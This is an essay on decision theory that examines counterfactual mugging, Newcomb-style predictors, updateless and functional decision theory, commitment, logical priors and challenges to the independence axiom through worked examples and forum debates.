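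A forecast of what will happen may not cover what would have happened otherwise. In *Inadmissible games and counterfactuals*, a time traveller offers a coin toss that pays $2 on heads and costs $1 on tails, and says that every fair coin tossed today will land tails. If the agent tosses, it expects to lose $1. But if it doesn't, his forecast doesn't cover how the coin would have landed, so tossing might seem to have been worth an expected 50 cents. Some versions of causal decision theory therefore favour whichever option the agent expects not to take, while evidential decision theory and David Lewis's causal theory recommend not tossing.

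A single accuracy figure can be just as incomplete. If 99 per cent of people would pay Omega, a predictor that forecasts payment for everyone is right 99 per cent of the time. But a refuser then also gets the $10,000 on heads, so refusing is worth $5,000 and paying is worth $4,950. Neal rules this out by requiring the predictor to be equally accurate for both choices, and he adds that nothing an agent knows about itself should change the accuracy figure. He shows why with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger about a game-show oracle that is right 99 per cent of the time. The oracle asks one contestant a single question, whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so before she chooses she can work out that the opaque box is empty.

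Randomising raises the same issue. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone who randomises, which Neal thinks is as arbitrary as penalising people who use logarithms. But if randomising is allowed, the predictor's overall accuracy may not apply to an individual participant. In Neal's example, half the participants take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the groups apart is right 80 per cent of the time. However, a participant who knows that she is in the first group also knows that her box is full, so she can be certain that the forecast is right if she takes one box and wrong if she takes both.

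In counterfactual mugging, the best policy can depend on how Omega treats agents that randomise. Suppose the agent pays with probability r. If Omega runs one simulation and rewards the agent only if the simulation pays, the policy is worth $4,950r, so the agent should always pay. If Omega rewards any agent whose r is at least ½, the agent should pay exactly half the time, which is worth $5,000 − $25 = $4,975. If Omega requires r to be more than ½, there is no best policy, because the agent can always do slightly better by moving r closer to ½. Under the last two rules, the reward jumps at r = ½. Cooper and colleagues show that for some rules with jumps, no reasonable set of beliefs about being simulated will always let a causal agent follow the best policy.

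## Arguments for and against paying for a counterfactual gain

At Nesov's stakes, the policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950 before the toss, and an agent that has heard "tails" loses $100 by following it. Nobody disputes the arithmetic once a predictor problem is fully specified, but people disagree about which of these numbers should guide the agent. If the agent wants only money, its utility equals dollars, and it values each branch separately, then it has no regret or sense of fairness that could give it another reason to pay or refuse.

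### The commitment the agent never made

The usual argument for paying has two premises:

1. If the agent had known about the game before the toss, it would have committed itself to paying on tails.
2. A rational agent does what it would have committed itself to doing, even if it never had the chance to commit.

It follows that the agent should pay.

The first premise is fairly safe. *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a contract with a third party under which the agent forfeits $1,000 if it refuses Omega. The agent would then pay $100 on tails to avoid losing $1,000, and Omega would foresee this, so the contract is worth $4,950 on average. A causal agent would sign only if its signature could still influence the forecast. If Omega made the forecast before the agent was born, a causal agent would expect to lose $50 on average by signing.

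Nesov rules out any such contract, so the argument depends mostly on the second premise. That premise is also harder to accept here than in Newcomb's problem, where a one-boxer who only acts as if committed still nearly always gets the million. Here, an agent that acts as if committed after hearing "tails" only loses $100.

One commenter on Nesov's post replies that if you want to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens, you had better do X when Y happens. This is true almost by definition. Omega rewards agents that would pay on tails, and an agent that refuses on tails isn't one of them. But the disposition to pay was useful because it could earn a reward on heads, and the commenter doesn't explain why an agent should still act on it after tails.

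Another commenter offers an everyday version of the problem. A company sells $100 lottery tickets with a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left, one of which must win. The seller calls while a customer is out, so her neighbour Bob buys one of them for her, and it loses. Many people would say that she owes Bob $100, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But Bob spent his own money on her behalf, and she will still live near him. Omega spent nothing and will never return, so the intuition about Bob is weak evidence for paying Omega.

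### Binding oneself

One can also argue for paying from the value of commitment, without claiming that an imaginary contract binds anyone. Before the toss, an agent that expects to refuse on tails would spend up to $4,950 on a device that forces it to pay. An agent that will pay anyway doesn't need the device. If a theory of choice makes its followers want protection from their own later decisions, that seems to count against the theory.

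Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, deny that it does. In their main example, Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that she answers every offer within an hour. Eve likes apples, but she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces. Taking one more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one. So for any piece, if she is sure that taking it won't influence her later choices, she does better to take it. She therefore takes them all and is expelled.

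Arntzenius and colleagues accept this result. They argue that people face individual decisions at particular times, and that someone who makes each of them rationally can't be faulted. Eve would benefit from being able to bind herself to a plan, but she isn't irrational for lacking that ability.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, generalises their defence into the principle that a bad result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents that can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects this principle because giving Eve the power to bind herself gives her extra options and so puts her in a different decision problem. A theory that handles the new problem well may still lead her to disaster in the old one. Omniscience would help her too, but nobody would excuse a theory's failures just because they affect only agents that aren't omniscient.

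Meacham challenges this excuse by describing a theory that doesn't fail without binding. Under *cohesive decision theory*, the agent finds the complete strategy with the highest expected utility, calculated from its initial probabilities and utilities, and then does what that strategy prescribes for its present situation. Eve may then stop at some point and stay in Eden. In counterfactual mugging, the evidential version of this rule works much like updateless choice, and an agent who follows it pays Omega if it initially considered the coin fair.

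But Eve's case is a weaker argument for paying Omega than it might seem. In Meacham's version, eating the whole apple adds 1 unit of utility and expulsion subtracts 10, so Eve can know from the start that she will end up nine units worse off than if she had taken nothing. An agent that refuses Omega on tails ends up $100 better off than one that pays, and does worse only on average over both branches. Someone can therefore agree with Meacham that a theory shouldn't lead its followers into certain ruin and still refuse to pay Omega.

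Acting as though one had bound oneself can also go badly. Meacham admits that, on his theory, an alcoholic should go to a bar whose atmosphere he enjoys even if he believes he would probably start drinking there, because the best strategy is to go and not drink.

### When both sides of the coin bring the same offer

The main argument for refusing starts from what the agent knows:

1. The agent knows that the coin landed tails.
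2. It should judge its options only by what would happen in possibilities that fit what it knows.
3. In all of those possibilities, paying leaves it $100 worse off.

So it should refuse.

Chris Leong and another forum member, Cousin_it, independently found a case that challenges the second premise. In *The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma*, Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a coin, tells the agent how it landed, and asks for $100 either way. Omega then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

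| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

Refusing on heads saves the agent $100 whatever it would do on tails, and vice versa. An agent that treats its choice on the other side of the coin as fixed will therefore refuse both times and get nothing, while an agent that pays both times gets $9,900 however the coin lands. A refuser in the original problem can say that payers do better only in a branch that never happened, but a refuser here can't, because payers are richer in the branch that did happen.

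An agent can do worse however the coin lands, even counting only the money it actually receives, if it conditions on the result and treats its choice on the other side as independent. From this, Leong argued more broadly that agents should evaluate policies rather than individual acts, and that the symmetry of the coin then makes paying the natural choice in the one-sided game as well.

A commenter pointed out that the second step doesn't follow. The agent can know that the coin landed tails without knowing what it would have done on heads. If it expects to choose the same way on both sides, paying now makes it likely that it would also have paid on heads, which is what earns it $10,000 now. This is how a one-boxer reasons, and it doesn't require caring about money on heads. Such reasoning gives the agent no reason to pay in the one-sided game, because on tails Omega never gives it anything.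 Leong agreed that paying in his game doesn't commit an agent to paying in the original.

He then suggested making the sides unequal, with Omega asking for $200 on tails. An agent could no longer take it for granted that it would do the same on both sides. But the link between the two choices doesn't have to be perfect. Let a be the probability that the agent would pay on the other side given that it pays on this one, and b the probability given that it refuses on this one. An evidential agent compares

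10,000a − 100 with 10,000b,

and pays if a exceeds b by more than one percentage point. Doubling the cost only raises this to two percentage points. Unless the two requests are so different that the agent's answer to one is almost no guide to its answer to the other, the agent can still pay for the sake of its actual money.

An example from Arntzenius that Meacham discusses has the opposite result. An agent bets on each of ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees have a 90 per cent chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. If an evidential agent hears that it will win, it prefers to win $2, and if it hears that it will lose, it prefers to lose $1. It therefore always bets on the Red Sox and can expect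 to lose $7 over the series. A causal agent ignores the predictor, bets on the Yankees, and can expect to gain $7.

The evidential agent thus does badly at baseball and well in Leong's game, while the causal agent does the reverse, although both condition on everything they hear. Neither case shows that conditioning is itself a mistake. An agent that selects whole policies does well in both, which counts in its favour. But it actually receives the money it earns in these cases, so a refuser can grant this advantage and still not pay Omega in the one-sided game.

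A causal agent may not be troubled by getting $0 in Leong's game either. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that an agent directly controls only its present act and should treat its future acts like those of another person. A causal theorist can then compare the agent's choices on heads and on tails to those of two prisoners who each choose rationally but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. People who find this convincing in Newcomb's problem will probably find it convincing here too.

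*The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) makes that position more expensive. Omega again asks for money on both sides of the coin, but only $1. If it predicted that the agent would have refused had the coin landed the other way, it does $1 million of damage to the agent. Payers lose $1 and refusers lose $1 million, however the coin lands. The post argues that a decision theory that fails with perfect predictors probably has deeper problems. That may be right, but the higher stakes don't make this case any more like the one-sided game, because an evidential agent pays here to protect its own actual money. It pays the $1 if doing so lowers the chance that it would have refused on the other side by more than one in a million.

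### Not caring about heads

Another argument for refusing to pay appeals to what the agent cares about. An agent that gives no weight to branches it knows aren't actual will refuse to pay Omega, and expected utility theory allows it to value money that way.

Defenders of paying answer that before the toss the agent cared equally about a dollar on heads and a dollar on tails, and that learning how the coin landed should change its beliefs but not its values. An agent that refuses to pay can reply that its values haven't changed, because it still weights every outcome by its probability and the probability of heads is now zero. The disagreement is then about probabilities again.

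A commenter on Leong's post suggests an intermediate position: giving branches that didn't happen some weight, which shrinks as they recede into the past. If the agent values a dollar on heads as much as w dollars on tails, it pays when 10,000w exceeds 100, or when w is above 0.01. It is hard to see what could make one value of w correct, but at these stakes an agent doesn't need to care much about the heads branch to pay.

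Agreeing to Omega's request is much harder to accept when the stakes are higher. In one commenter's version, Omega would have explained how to build friendly artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, and now asks the agent to murder 15 people. Another commenter says they would do it. Others reply that someone who seems to be hearing this offer has more likely gone insane than met Omega. That is a sensible reason to doubt the offer, but anyone who thinks the agent should refuse even a real one needs either a rule against murder or an objection that also applies to paying the $100.

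### Whether the case for paying is circular

The argument that agents that pay do better on average doesn't explain why an agent that sees tails should count the money it would have received on heads. The average already includes that money, so the argument assumes that the money should count.

This is a fair objection to the bare claim that payers do better. Defenders reply that most people who think about the problem haven't seen the coin land tails. They are working out how to decide in future, and both results are still possible for them, so an average over both is the right measure. Critics accept this for future tosses, since committing now is clearly valuable. They deny that the argument applies to an agent that meets Omega without having considered the problem before, which is how Nesov described the case.

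Critics of cohesive decision theory similarly ask why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial probabilities instead of its current ones. Meacham replies that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current probabilities, the question assumes the theory he disputes. The same reply works against people who refuse to pay, because they compare −$100 with $0 and so count only the money on tails. Each side therefore measures success in a way that the other has no reason to accept.

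Meacham judges a theory by whether it gives intuitively correct answers across many cases. By that standard, Eve's apple supports theories that use initial probabilities, but Omega's request doesn't obviously support them. Even Nesov says that giving up the $100 seems absurd once the coin has landed.

### Philosophers against functional decision theory

Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, involves the same disagreement about how to measure success. Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and the victim is sure never to face a similar situation again. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, since it is too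 late for the victim to avoid being blackmailed. He admits that neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that functional agents do better than causal ones. Schwarz replies that this depends on the comparison. Among people who are being blackmailed, those who pay do better. Functional agents may do better over a lifetime, because they face blackmail less often, but then the question is which kind of agent an engineer should build. The answer could change if someone set out to punish functional agents. Even where refusing blackmail is useful, the engineer could build a causal agent with enough pride to prefer ruining the blackmailer to paying. But an agent that wants only money has no such pride, and pride wouldn't make an agent pay Omega.

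In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He values existing, even miserably, and has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so the theory implies that he should have them. Someone in his position who followed causal decision theory would not have children and would have a much better life.

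The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more violent example in a 2019 critique. An agent must take one of two boxes. The left box is free, and the right one costs $100. A predictor that errs once in 10²⁴ cases put a bomb in the left box if it forecast that the agent would take the right one. The agent can see the bomb. Functional decision theory still recommends the left box, because a policy of taking it leads to death only once in 10²⁴ cases, while a policy of taking the right box always costs $100. The theory would recommend paying only if the agent valued its life at more than $10²⁶.

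Defenders can say that the person looking at the bomb is the one case in a trillion trillion, and that anyone choosing a policy beforehand would accept the risk. This is consistent, but it again relies on the earlier viewpoint. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim superiority only for problems in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its own actual and counterfactual behaviour. This restriction excludes problems in which someone punishes agents for their decision theory itself, and the example with the father, whose behaviour matters as well as the son's, but it doesn't exclude the bomb.

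### A predictor who rewards refusal

Instead of punishing a theory, a predictor could punish the act of paying Omega. No-mega, introduced above, gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. This suggests another argument against paying:

1. The value of a policy depends on every predictor that might respond to it.
2. Before any observation, No-mega is as likely as Omega.
3. So the policy of paying has no advantage.

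If the premises are true, refusing is better, because paying has the higher expected payoff only if No-mega's probability is below about a third. This is partly because No-mega doesn't toss a coin. If it also paid out only on heads, refusing would still be better at even odds, but only slightly, with an expected payoff of $2,500 compared with $2,475 for paying.

Defenders of paying can reply that the agent has met Omega and has no evidence that No-mega exists, but this reply relies on something the agent has observed. One commenter argues that if the agent goes back to the probabilities it had before observing anything, it has to take No-mega into account, and if it uses everything it has observed, it knows that the coin landed tails. Defenders of paying therefore need a reason why the agent should use what it has learned about Omega but not what it has learned about the coin.

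Supporters of paying can answer the No-mega objection if the unseen predictors cancel out, because Omega's own offer then favours paying. For every No-mega that rewards refusal, one can imagine another being that rewards payment, and without evidence for either, the agent may treat them as equally likely. The agent can also adopt a policy of paying in exactly the situation Nesov describes and refusing wherever it has learned that a No-mega is at work. It seems plausible that the unseen predictors cancel out, but nobody knows how to estimate their probabilities, so the objection somewhat weakens the claim that paying is simply a matter of arithmetic.

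### Choosing a prior

Even without No-mega, the case for paying depends on the probability of heads from which the agent starts. If that probability is h and Omega is always right, the policy of paying is worth

10,000h − 100(1 − h),

which is positive when h is above 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. An agent that gave tails a probability of 1 from the start has h = 0. For this agent the policy of paying is worth −$100, so even updateless choice tells it to refuse.

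At the moment of choice, this agent and one that learned the result from Omega have the same beliefs about the coin. The only difference is that one of them earlier assigned, or could have assigned, a probability of ½ to the result. Supporters of updateless choice think the earlier probability should still guide the agent, while critics think better information has replaced it.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* discusses which earlier probability the agent should use. An urn contains a red or a blue marble. If it is blue, Omega asks the agent for 1,000 units of utility, and if it is red, Omega gives the same amount to an agent that would have paid. If p is the probability of red, the policy of paying is worth 1,000(2p − 1), so the agent should pay only if p is above ½. Suppose, though, that the agent has investigated the marble for years and its estimate has varied, perhaps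 from 0.6 one year to 0.4 the next. It should pay if it uses the first estimate but refuse if it uses the second. A prediction market unknown to the agent may have given yet another probability.

This problem is easy to miss with a fair coin because almost everyone assigns heads the same probability until the coin lands. Meacham considers several choices of probabilities for the general case. Using the first probabilities an agent ever had seems arbitrary to him, so he prefers those the agent ought to have with no evidence, or those an ideal subject in its situation would have started with. Philosophers disagree about whether all agents ought to start with the same probabilities.

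The physicist Josh von Korff took a more practical approach, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described in 2007. Von Korff's agent plans all its future decisions to maximise expected utility by its present probabilities, then sticks to the plan. It pays if it made the plan before the coin landed, and refuses if it already knew when it made the plan that the coin had landed tails. The rule is clear and easy to argue for, but it doesn't apply to the agent in Nesov's story, which had no plan.

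### A coin made of arithmetic

The choice of prior matters even more if a mathematical fact replaces the coin toss. In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a 2009 post, Nesov uses whether the 10,000th digit of pi is even or odd. Omega reports that the digit is even and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid the $100 if it were even.

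An agent that hasn't calculated the digit may reasonably assign a probability of ½ to its being even. The commitment argument implies that the agent should then pay even after checking the digit. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) concludes that a program that bets on digits as it bets on coins seems to need a fixed prior over mathematical facts, and would keep paying even when the answer was as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

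One argument against always paying depends on how Omega makes its forecast. Suppose that when the digit is odd, Omega works out what the agent would do on being told "even", and faithfully includes any calculation the agent would make. The agent in the forecast calculates the digit and finds that it is odd. It infers that it is part of a forecast and agrees to pay, so the real agent gets $10,000. When the digit really is even, the agent confirms this and refuses. By the original odds, this policy of trusting its own calculation is worth $5,000 to the agent, compared with $4,950 for always paying.

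However, Omega may not work like this. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* argues that the problem isn't well defined if the agent verifies the digit. An agent can't correctly verify that an odd digit is even, so there is no answer to what it would do after that. Omega could instead ask what the agent would do if its calculation malfunctioned and returned "even". Always paying would then be worth $4,950 again and refusing would be worth nothing, but the agent would have to choose as though its own arithmetic might be wrong.

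It is also unclear what a prior over arithmetic would look like. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a 2013 attempt to assign each mathematical theory a quality between 0 and 1, based on how many consistency conditions it satisfies. The attempt had problems with statements about what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different. Schwarz raises a related problem for the impossible suppositions in functional decision theory. An agent that supposes a mathematical falsehood presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the supposition is false. The agent's degrees of belief then violate the ordinary laws of probability.

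The stakes can be much larger than $100. In *A problem about bargaining and logical uncertainty*, an agent that wants paperclips can commit, before it can calculate the millionth digit of pi, to giving up control of the universe if the digit turns out to give it control. This exchanges an even chance of 10¹⁰ paperclips for an even chance of 10²⁰. The exchange looks excellent beforehand but terrible to an agent that has just calculated the digit.

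Few people would pay if Omega used the first digit of pi in place of a coin, because they can't remember thinking about pi without knowing that it begins with 3. Most have never known the 10,000th digit. An agent that learns mathematics gradually has to draw the line between refusing and paying somewhere between these two cases, and the arguments for paying don't determine where.

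## Predictor problems when utility is not separable

The dispute over Omega has so far concerned agents that value each branch separately. A short argument seems to show that such an agent can't pay without violating the independence axiom. If that were true, expected utility theory would settle the dispute in favour of refusing.

### An apparent violation of independence

Write P for losing $100, N for losing nothing, and M for whatever the heads branch brings.

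1. An agent that wants money prefers N to P.
2. An agent that pays Omega prefers ½P + ½M to ½N + ½M.
3. Under independence, mixing N and P with the same M can't reverse the preference between them.

The argument that paying violates independence fails because it uses M for two different things. Heads brings $10,000 to an agent that would pay and nothing to one that wouldn't. The agent is therefore comparing an even chance of −$100 or $10,000 with a certainty of $0, and these have no part in common that independence would let us cancel.

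A proper test of independence would hold the heads payoff fixed, for example at $10,000, whatever the agent does. Losing $100 on tails would then give an average payoff of $4,950, and keeping it would give $5,000. The agent prefers to keep its $100, as independence requires, but Omega never offers a gamble in which the agent keeps its $100 on tails and still gets $10,000 on heads.

The axiom doesn't apply even if we treat M as a single thing, the promise of $10,000 to anyone who would have paid. The axiom is about gambles whose outcomes are already settled, and that promise has no definite value until we know what the agent would do. The sure-thing principle doesn't help either, because the two policies differ on both heads and tails, so there is no shared branch to set aside.

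An agent can therefore satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, have fully separable utility, and still pay, if it evaluates whole policies using its prior probabilities and treats the predictor's forecast as depending on the policy. An agent that refuses to pay can also satisfy the axioms.

Paying does seem to conflict with decision-tree separability, the premise in Hammond's theorem that a choice depends only on what can still happen. But whether it does depends on how broadly we read the premise. In Hammond's trees, each path ends in a fixed outcome and each chance fork has fixed probabilities. Counterfactual mugging doesn't fit such a tree. If the tree starts with the coin, the heads payoff depends on what the agent chooses on another path. If it starts with Omega's forecast, every path has a fixed payoff, but the probability of each forecast depends on what the agent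 later chooses.

In the trees that Hammond considered, an expected utility maximiser that selects whole policies makes the same choices as one that updates and chooses afresh, except perhaps when options tie or a branch has zero probability. Their choices otherwise differ only when something links the payoffs of different branches.

### What a cautious agent would pay

Now suppose the agent isn't an expected utility maximiser. The cautious agent from the earlier sections uses Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² and values money linearly. If it pays c on tails for a prize of Z on heads, the policy is worth

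V(pay) = −c + ¼(Z + c) = (Z − 3c)/4,

and refusing is worth 0. It therefore pays only if the prize is more than three times the cost, whereas an expected utility maximiser with linear utility pays whenever the prize exceeds the cost. For other risk functions, the prize must exceed the cost by a factor of (1 − r(½))/r(½).

At Nesov's stakes this makes little difference, since the cautious agent values the policy of paying at $2,425. It also needs only a slightly better predictor. If Omega's forecast is right with probability q, paying is worth 2,500q² − 75 and refusing is worth 2,500(1 − q)², so the cautious agent pays when q is above 0.515, compared with 0.505 for the expected utility maximiser.

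With smaller prizes, whether an agent pays depends on why it is cautious. The table gives the prize above which each of four agents would pay $100, when all four choose a policy before the toss.

| Agent | Prize must exceed |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, linear in money | $100 |
| Expected utility, logarithmic, with wealth of $1,000 | $111.11 |
| Expected utility, minus a quarter of any missed gain on tails | $166.67 |
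| Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² | $300 |

If the prize is $250, only the risk-weighted agent refuses. Its threshold stays at $300 however rich it is, while the logarithmic agent's threshold falls towards $100 as its wealth grows.

The third agent, from the small coin bet at the start, minds a loss more when it missed a bigger win. Here value dependence and payoff dependence combine. Only an agent that would pay has missed anything when the coin lands tails, because a refuser would have won nothing on heads. The policy of paying therefore creates both the prize and the disappointment. At Nesov's stakes, that policy is worth $3,687.50 before the toss. But once the agent knows the coin landed tails, paying is worth −100 − ¼ × 10,100 = −$2,625, so this agent has a far stronger reason to break its plan than one that cares only about its own money.

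All four agents refuse to pay if they condition on tails before choosing. This weakens one of the usual arguments for expected utility. In ordinary decision trees, an expected utility maximiser never wants to abandon its plan, while the cautious agent has to be resolute. But both have to be resolute in Omega's problem, so someone who thinks an expected utility maximiser should pay can't fault the cautious agent for having to act against its later preferences.

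In Newcomb's problem, the risk function rarely changes the choice. A causal agent takes both boxes whatever its risk function, because doing so adds $1,000 whatever the predictor did. If the predictor is 99% accurate, an evidential or functional agent with r(p) = p² values taking one box at $980,100 and taking both at $1,100. It would take both only if r(0.99) and r(0.01) differed by less than 0.001, which for r(p) = p^k requires k to be at least about 690.

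### Whether arguments for independence require updating

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who wrote *Embedded Agency* with Demski, thinks the arguments for independence prove too much. He says that every argument he knows for having a utility function assumes or implies that once an agent observes something, it stops caring about the possibilities in which it would have observed something else. Anyone convinced by such arguments should probably also accept that they should update, and so refuse Omega. Garrabrant would rather give up independence.

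He is right that Hammond's argument fails without decision-tree separability. Savage's businessman reasons similarly when he ignores what he would have got if the other party had won.

But an agent that pays Omega can still accept independence, depending on why it accepts Hammond's premise. If it thinks that a branch it has ruled out is no longer its concern, it has to refuse Omega, as Garrabrant says. Or it might think that the other branch doesn't matter because nothing it does now makes any difference there. That is true in Hammond's trees but false in counterfactual mugging, where being an agent that pays on tails earns it the money on heads. An agent that accepts the premise for this second reason can therefore pay without rejecting independence.

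I think Garrabrant's point is a bigger problem for payers when they criticize other people's choices. Someone who pays Omega can't tell an Allais chooser that tickets 12 to 100 stop mattering once the draw has ruled them out. They have to say that such tickets can matter only through the payoffs, which the Allais chooser denies.

Updateless choice also doesn't require independence. Every policy leads to a gamble, and the agent can pick its favourite gamble using any complete and transitive ranking. In a discussion of Garrabrant's view, someone suggested that an updateless agent never faces the comparisons that independence governs, since it chooses one policy with one fixed prior and so never compares gambles with different probabilities. That doesn't follow, because the sure-thing principle compares acts over the same branches with the same probabilities. But the suggestion does raise Aumann's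 doubt again about whether an agent needs preferences between gambles it will never face.

### A couple deciding where to live

Garrabrant's example against independence involves a married couple, Alice and Bob, whom he treats as a single agent. Alice wants to live in Atlanta and Bob in Boston. There is an 80 per cent chance that Bob will be offered a job in California, which he would like best and which Alice likes about as much as Boston.

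Under Garrabrant's rule, which he calls geometric rationality, the agent calculates a plan's expected utility for each partner and then takes the geometric average. With two equally weighted partners, this ranks plans by the product of the two expected utilities. Suppose Alice's utilities for Atlanta, Boston and California are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and Bob's are 0.1, 0.7 and 1.

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Product |
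|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| California if offered, otherwise Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.492 |
| California if offered, otherwise Boston | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.470 |

The couple chooses Boston if California isn't a possibility, but Atlanta as a fallback in case the California offer doesn't come. The last two plans share California as an outcome, and it really is the same in both, so this time independence does fail. Bob does so well if the offer comes, which is likely, that it is fairer to favour Alice if it doesn't. The preference changes from Boston to Atlanta once the chance of the offer is above 5/9.

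Suppose the offer falls through and a trader lets them switch to Boston for a penny. If they reconsidered from scratch, they would accept and so pay to undo their own plan. Garrabrant replies that they don't want to switch, because they still take into account the possibility in which Bob went to California, and given that possibility they are content with Atlanta. He adds that even if they had never discussed a fallback, they could reason this way by asking what they would have agreed on. The argument for paying Omega also appeals to a commitment the agent never made, but this problem has no predictor.

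One objection is that independence holds again once the couple's utility depends on whether the offer came. If "Atlanta after a failed offer" and "Atlanta when there was never an offer" are different outcomes, the couple can rank them differently. But this isn't enough with the numbers above. If the offer had only a 50 per cent chance, Boston would be the better fallback, by 0.425 to 0.4125. The couple's ranking after a failed offer therefore depends on how likely the offer was, so the description of the outcome has to include that chance. Stefánsson and Bradley showed that this can be done for other attitudes to chance, but the objection then loses the simplicity that made it attractive. Critics could also reply that this dependence on earlier probabilities is exactly what they find strange about the couple's wants.

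Another objection draws on the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in the 1950s that if a group and its members all maximise expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever every member is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs. In this example, a weighted sum ranks Atlanta above Boston if Alice's weight is more than 1.2 times Bob's. The ranking is the same whether Atlanta is the only destination or a fallback, but it doesn't account for Bob probably having had his share already.

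Bob could also agree to compensate Alice if the offer fails and they go to Boston, which might leave both better off than the Atlanta plan. Garrabrant accepts that if they can transfer utility freely at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum. He made the example about where they will spend the rest of their lives because compensation for that seems hard to arrange.

The example is persuasive for much the same reason as Machina's example of a mother who owes something to each of two children. Garrabrant thinks a single person can treat their own competing desires the same way. That is harder to accept, because a desire that loses out, unlike a spouse, has no grounds for complaint.

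### Not knowing which copy one is

In all these cases only one branch is actual. But under indexical uncertainty, when an agent is uncertain about where it is in the world rather than what the world is like, more than one branch is actual. Dai (2009) argued in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* that independence makes no sense for this kind of uncertainty.

In his example, someone copies you in your sleep, and you and the copy wake up in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives you A if you are the original and B if you are the copy. You want at least one of you to receive a working vaccine, but you don't know which vaccine works. Since both of you will reason alike, you should press C.

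Now let p be the probability that you are the original. By using vaccine A as the common part of the mixture, and then vaccine B, we find that independence requires these two claims to be both true or both false:

- pA + (1 − p)A is better than pB + (1 − p)A.
- pA + (1 − p)B is better than pB + (1 − p)B.

But the first claim is false, because the agent prefers giving both people A to giving them one of each, and the second is true, because the agent prefers giving them one of each to giving both B. The proof doesn't assume a preference for A over B, though a commenter objected that it does and that the example rules this preference out. Without that preference, independence requires both claims to be false, and the second is still true.

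Samuelson defended independence by pointing out that only one outcome of a gamble can occur. Here both occur, so his defence doesn't apply. Dai distinguishes physical interaction between locations, which matches payoff dependence, from interaction in the agent's preferences, which matches value dependence.

We can avoid the problem by assigning utility to whole worlds. Pressing A then means "both of us get A", and pressing C means "we get one each". If exactly one vaccine works and each is equally likely to work, A succeeds half the time and C always does. This is an ordinary expected utility calculation over which vaccine works, and it satisfies independence, but it no longer uses the probability of being the original. A commenter restated the example as a simple two-player coordination game and asked what was interesting about it. Dai replied that if the solution never uses probabilities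 such as that of being the original, it is unclear what they mean.

Another commenter tried to find a failure of independence using money. You enter a room twice, and someone erases your memory in between, so you have to press the same button both times. Button X pays $100 with probability p at each press. Button Y pays $150 with the same probability, but only until it has paid once. Pressing X is worth 200p in total and pressing Y is worth 150(2p − p²), so Y is better only when p is below 2/3. The commenter pointed out that the buttons don't have the same chance of paying at any given press. You might be on your second visit and Y might already have paid, which lowers its chance to p(1 − p/2). Preferring X when p is above 2/3 therefore doesn't violate independence, even though Y's prize is larger. The mistake in the Omega example was similar, because two mixtures there also looked more alike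 than they were.

### Trade between possible worlds

In a comment on Dai's post, Nesov argued that the problem isn't limited to indexical uncertainty, because different possible worlds can trade with each other. Suppose history forks into two equally likely futures, with agent A existing in one and agent B in the other. Each can produce 10 units of what it values or 30 units of what the other values. Before the fork, each agent's expected payoff is 5 units if both produce for themselves and 15 if both produce for each other.

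The two parties to the trade can't meet or exchange anything. Each must be able to work out whether the other would keep to the deal, so each plays Omega's role in counterfactual mugging. Nesov thinks anyone who would pay Omega should accept this trade too.

One commenter fairly described this as a prisoner's dilemma spread over two worlds, with no explanation of why the prisoners would cooperate. The trade needs the same link between the two agents' choices that one-boxers rely on, and a causal agent will see no such link.

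Another commenter doubted that A can do anything for B in a world where B doesn't exist. Nesov replied that people care about worlds they are absent from. Hardly anyone would accept a penny a day for life in return for everyone else being tortured after their death. The commenter eventually agreed, noticing that the example stipulates that A can produce something B values. The trade therefore requires B to care about what happens in a branch that, from B's point of view, never occurred, so an agent that cares only about its own actual world has nothing to gain from it.

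Nesov's example doesn't establish his conclusion that independence is only an approximation, since both agents can value the two worlds separately and add up the results. As with Omega, the payoffs are linked, but the value an agent assigns to one world needn't depend on what happens in the other.

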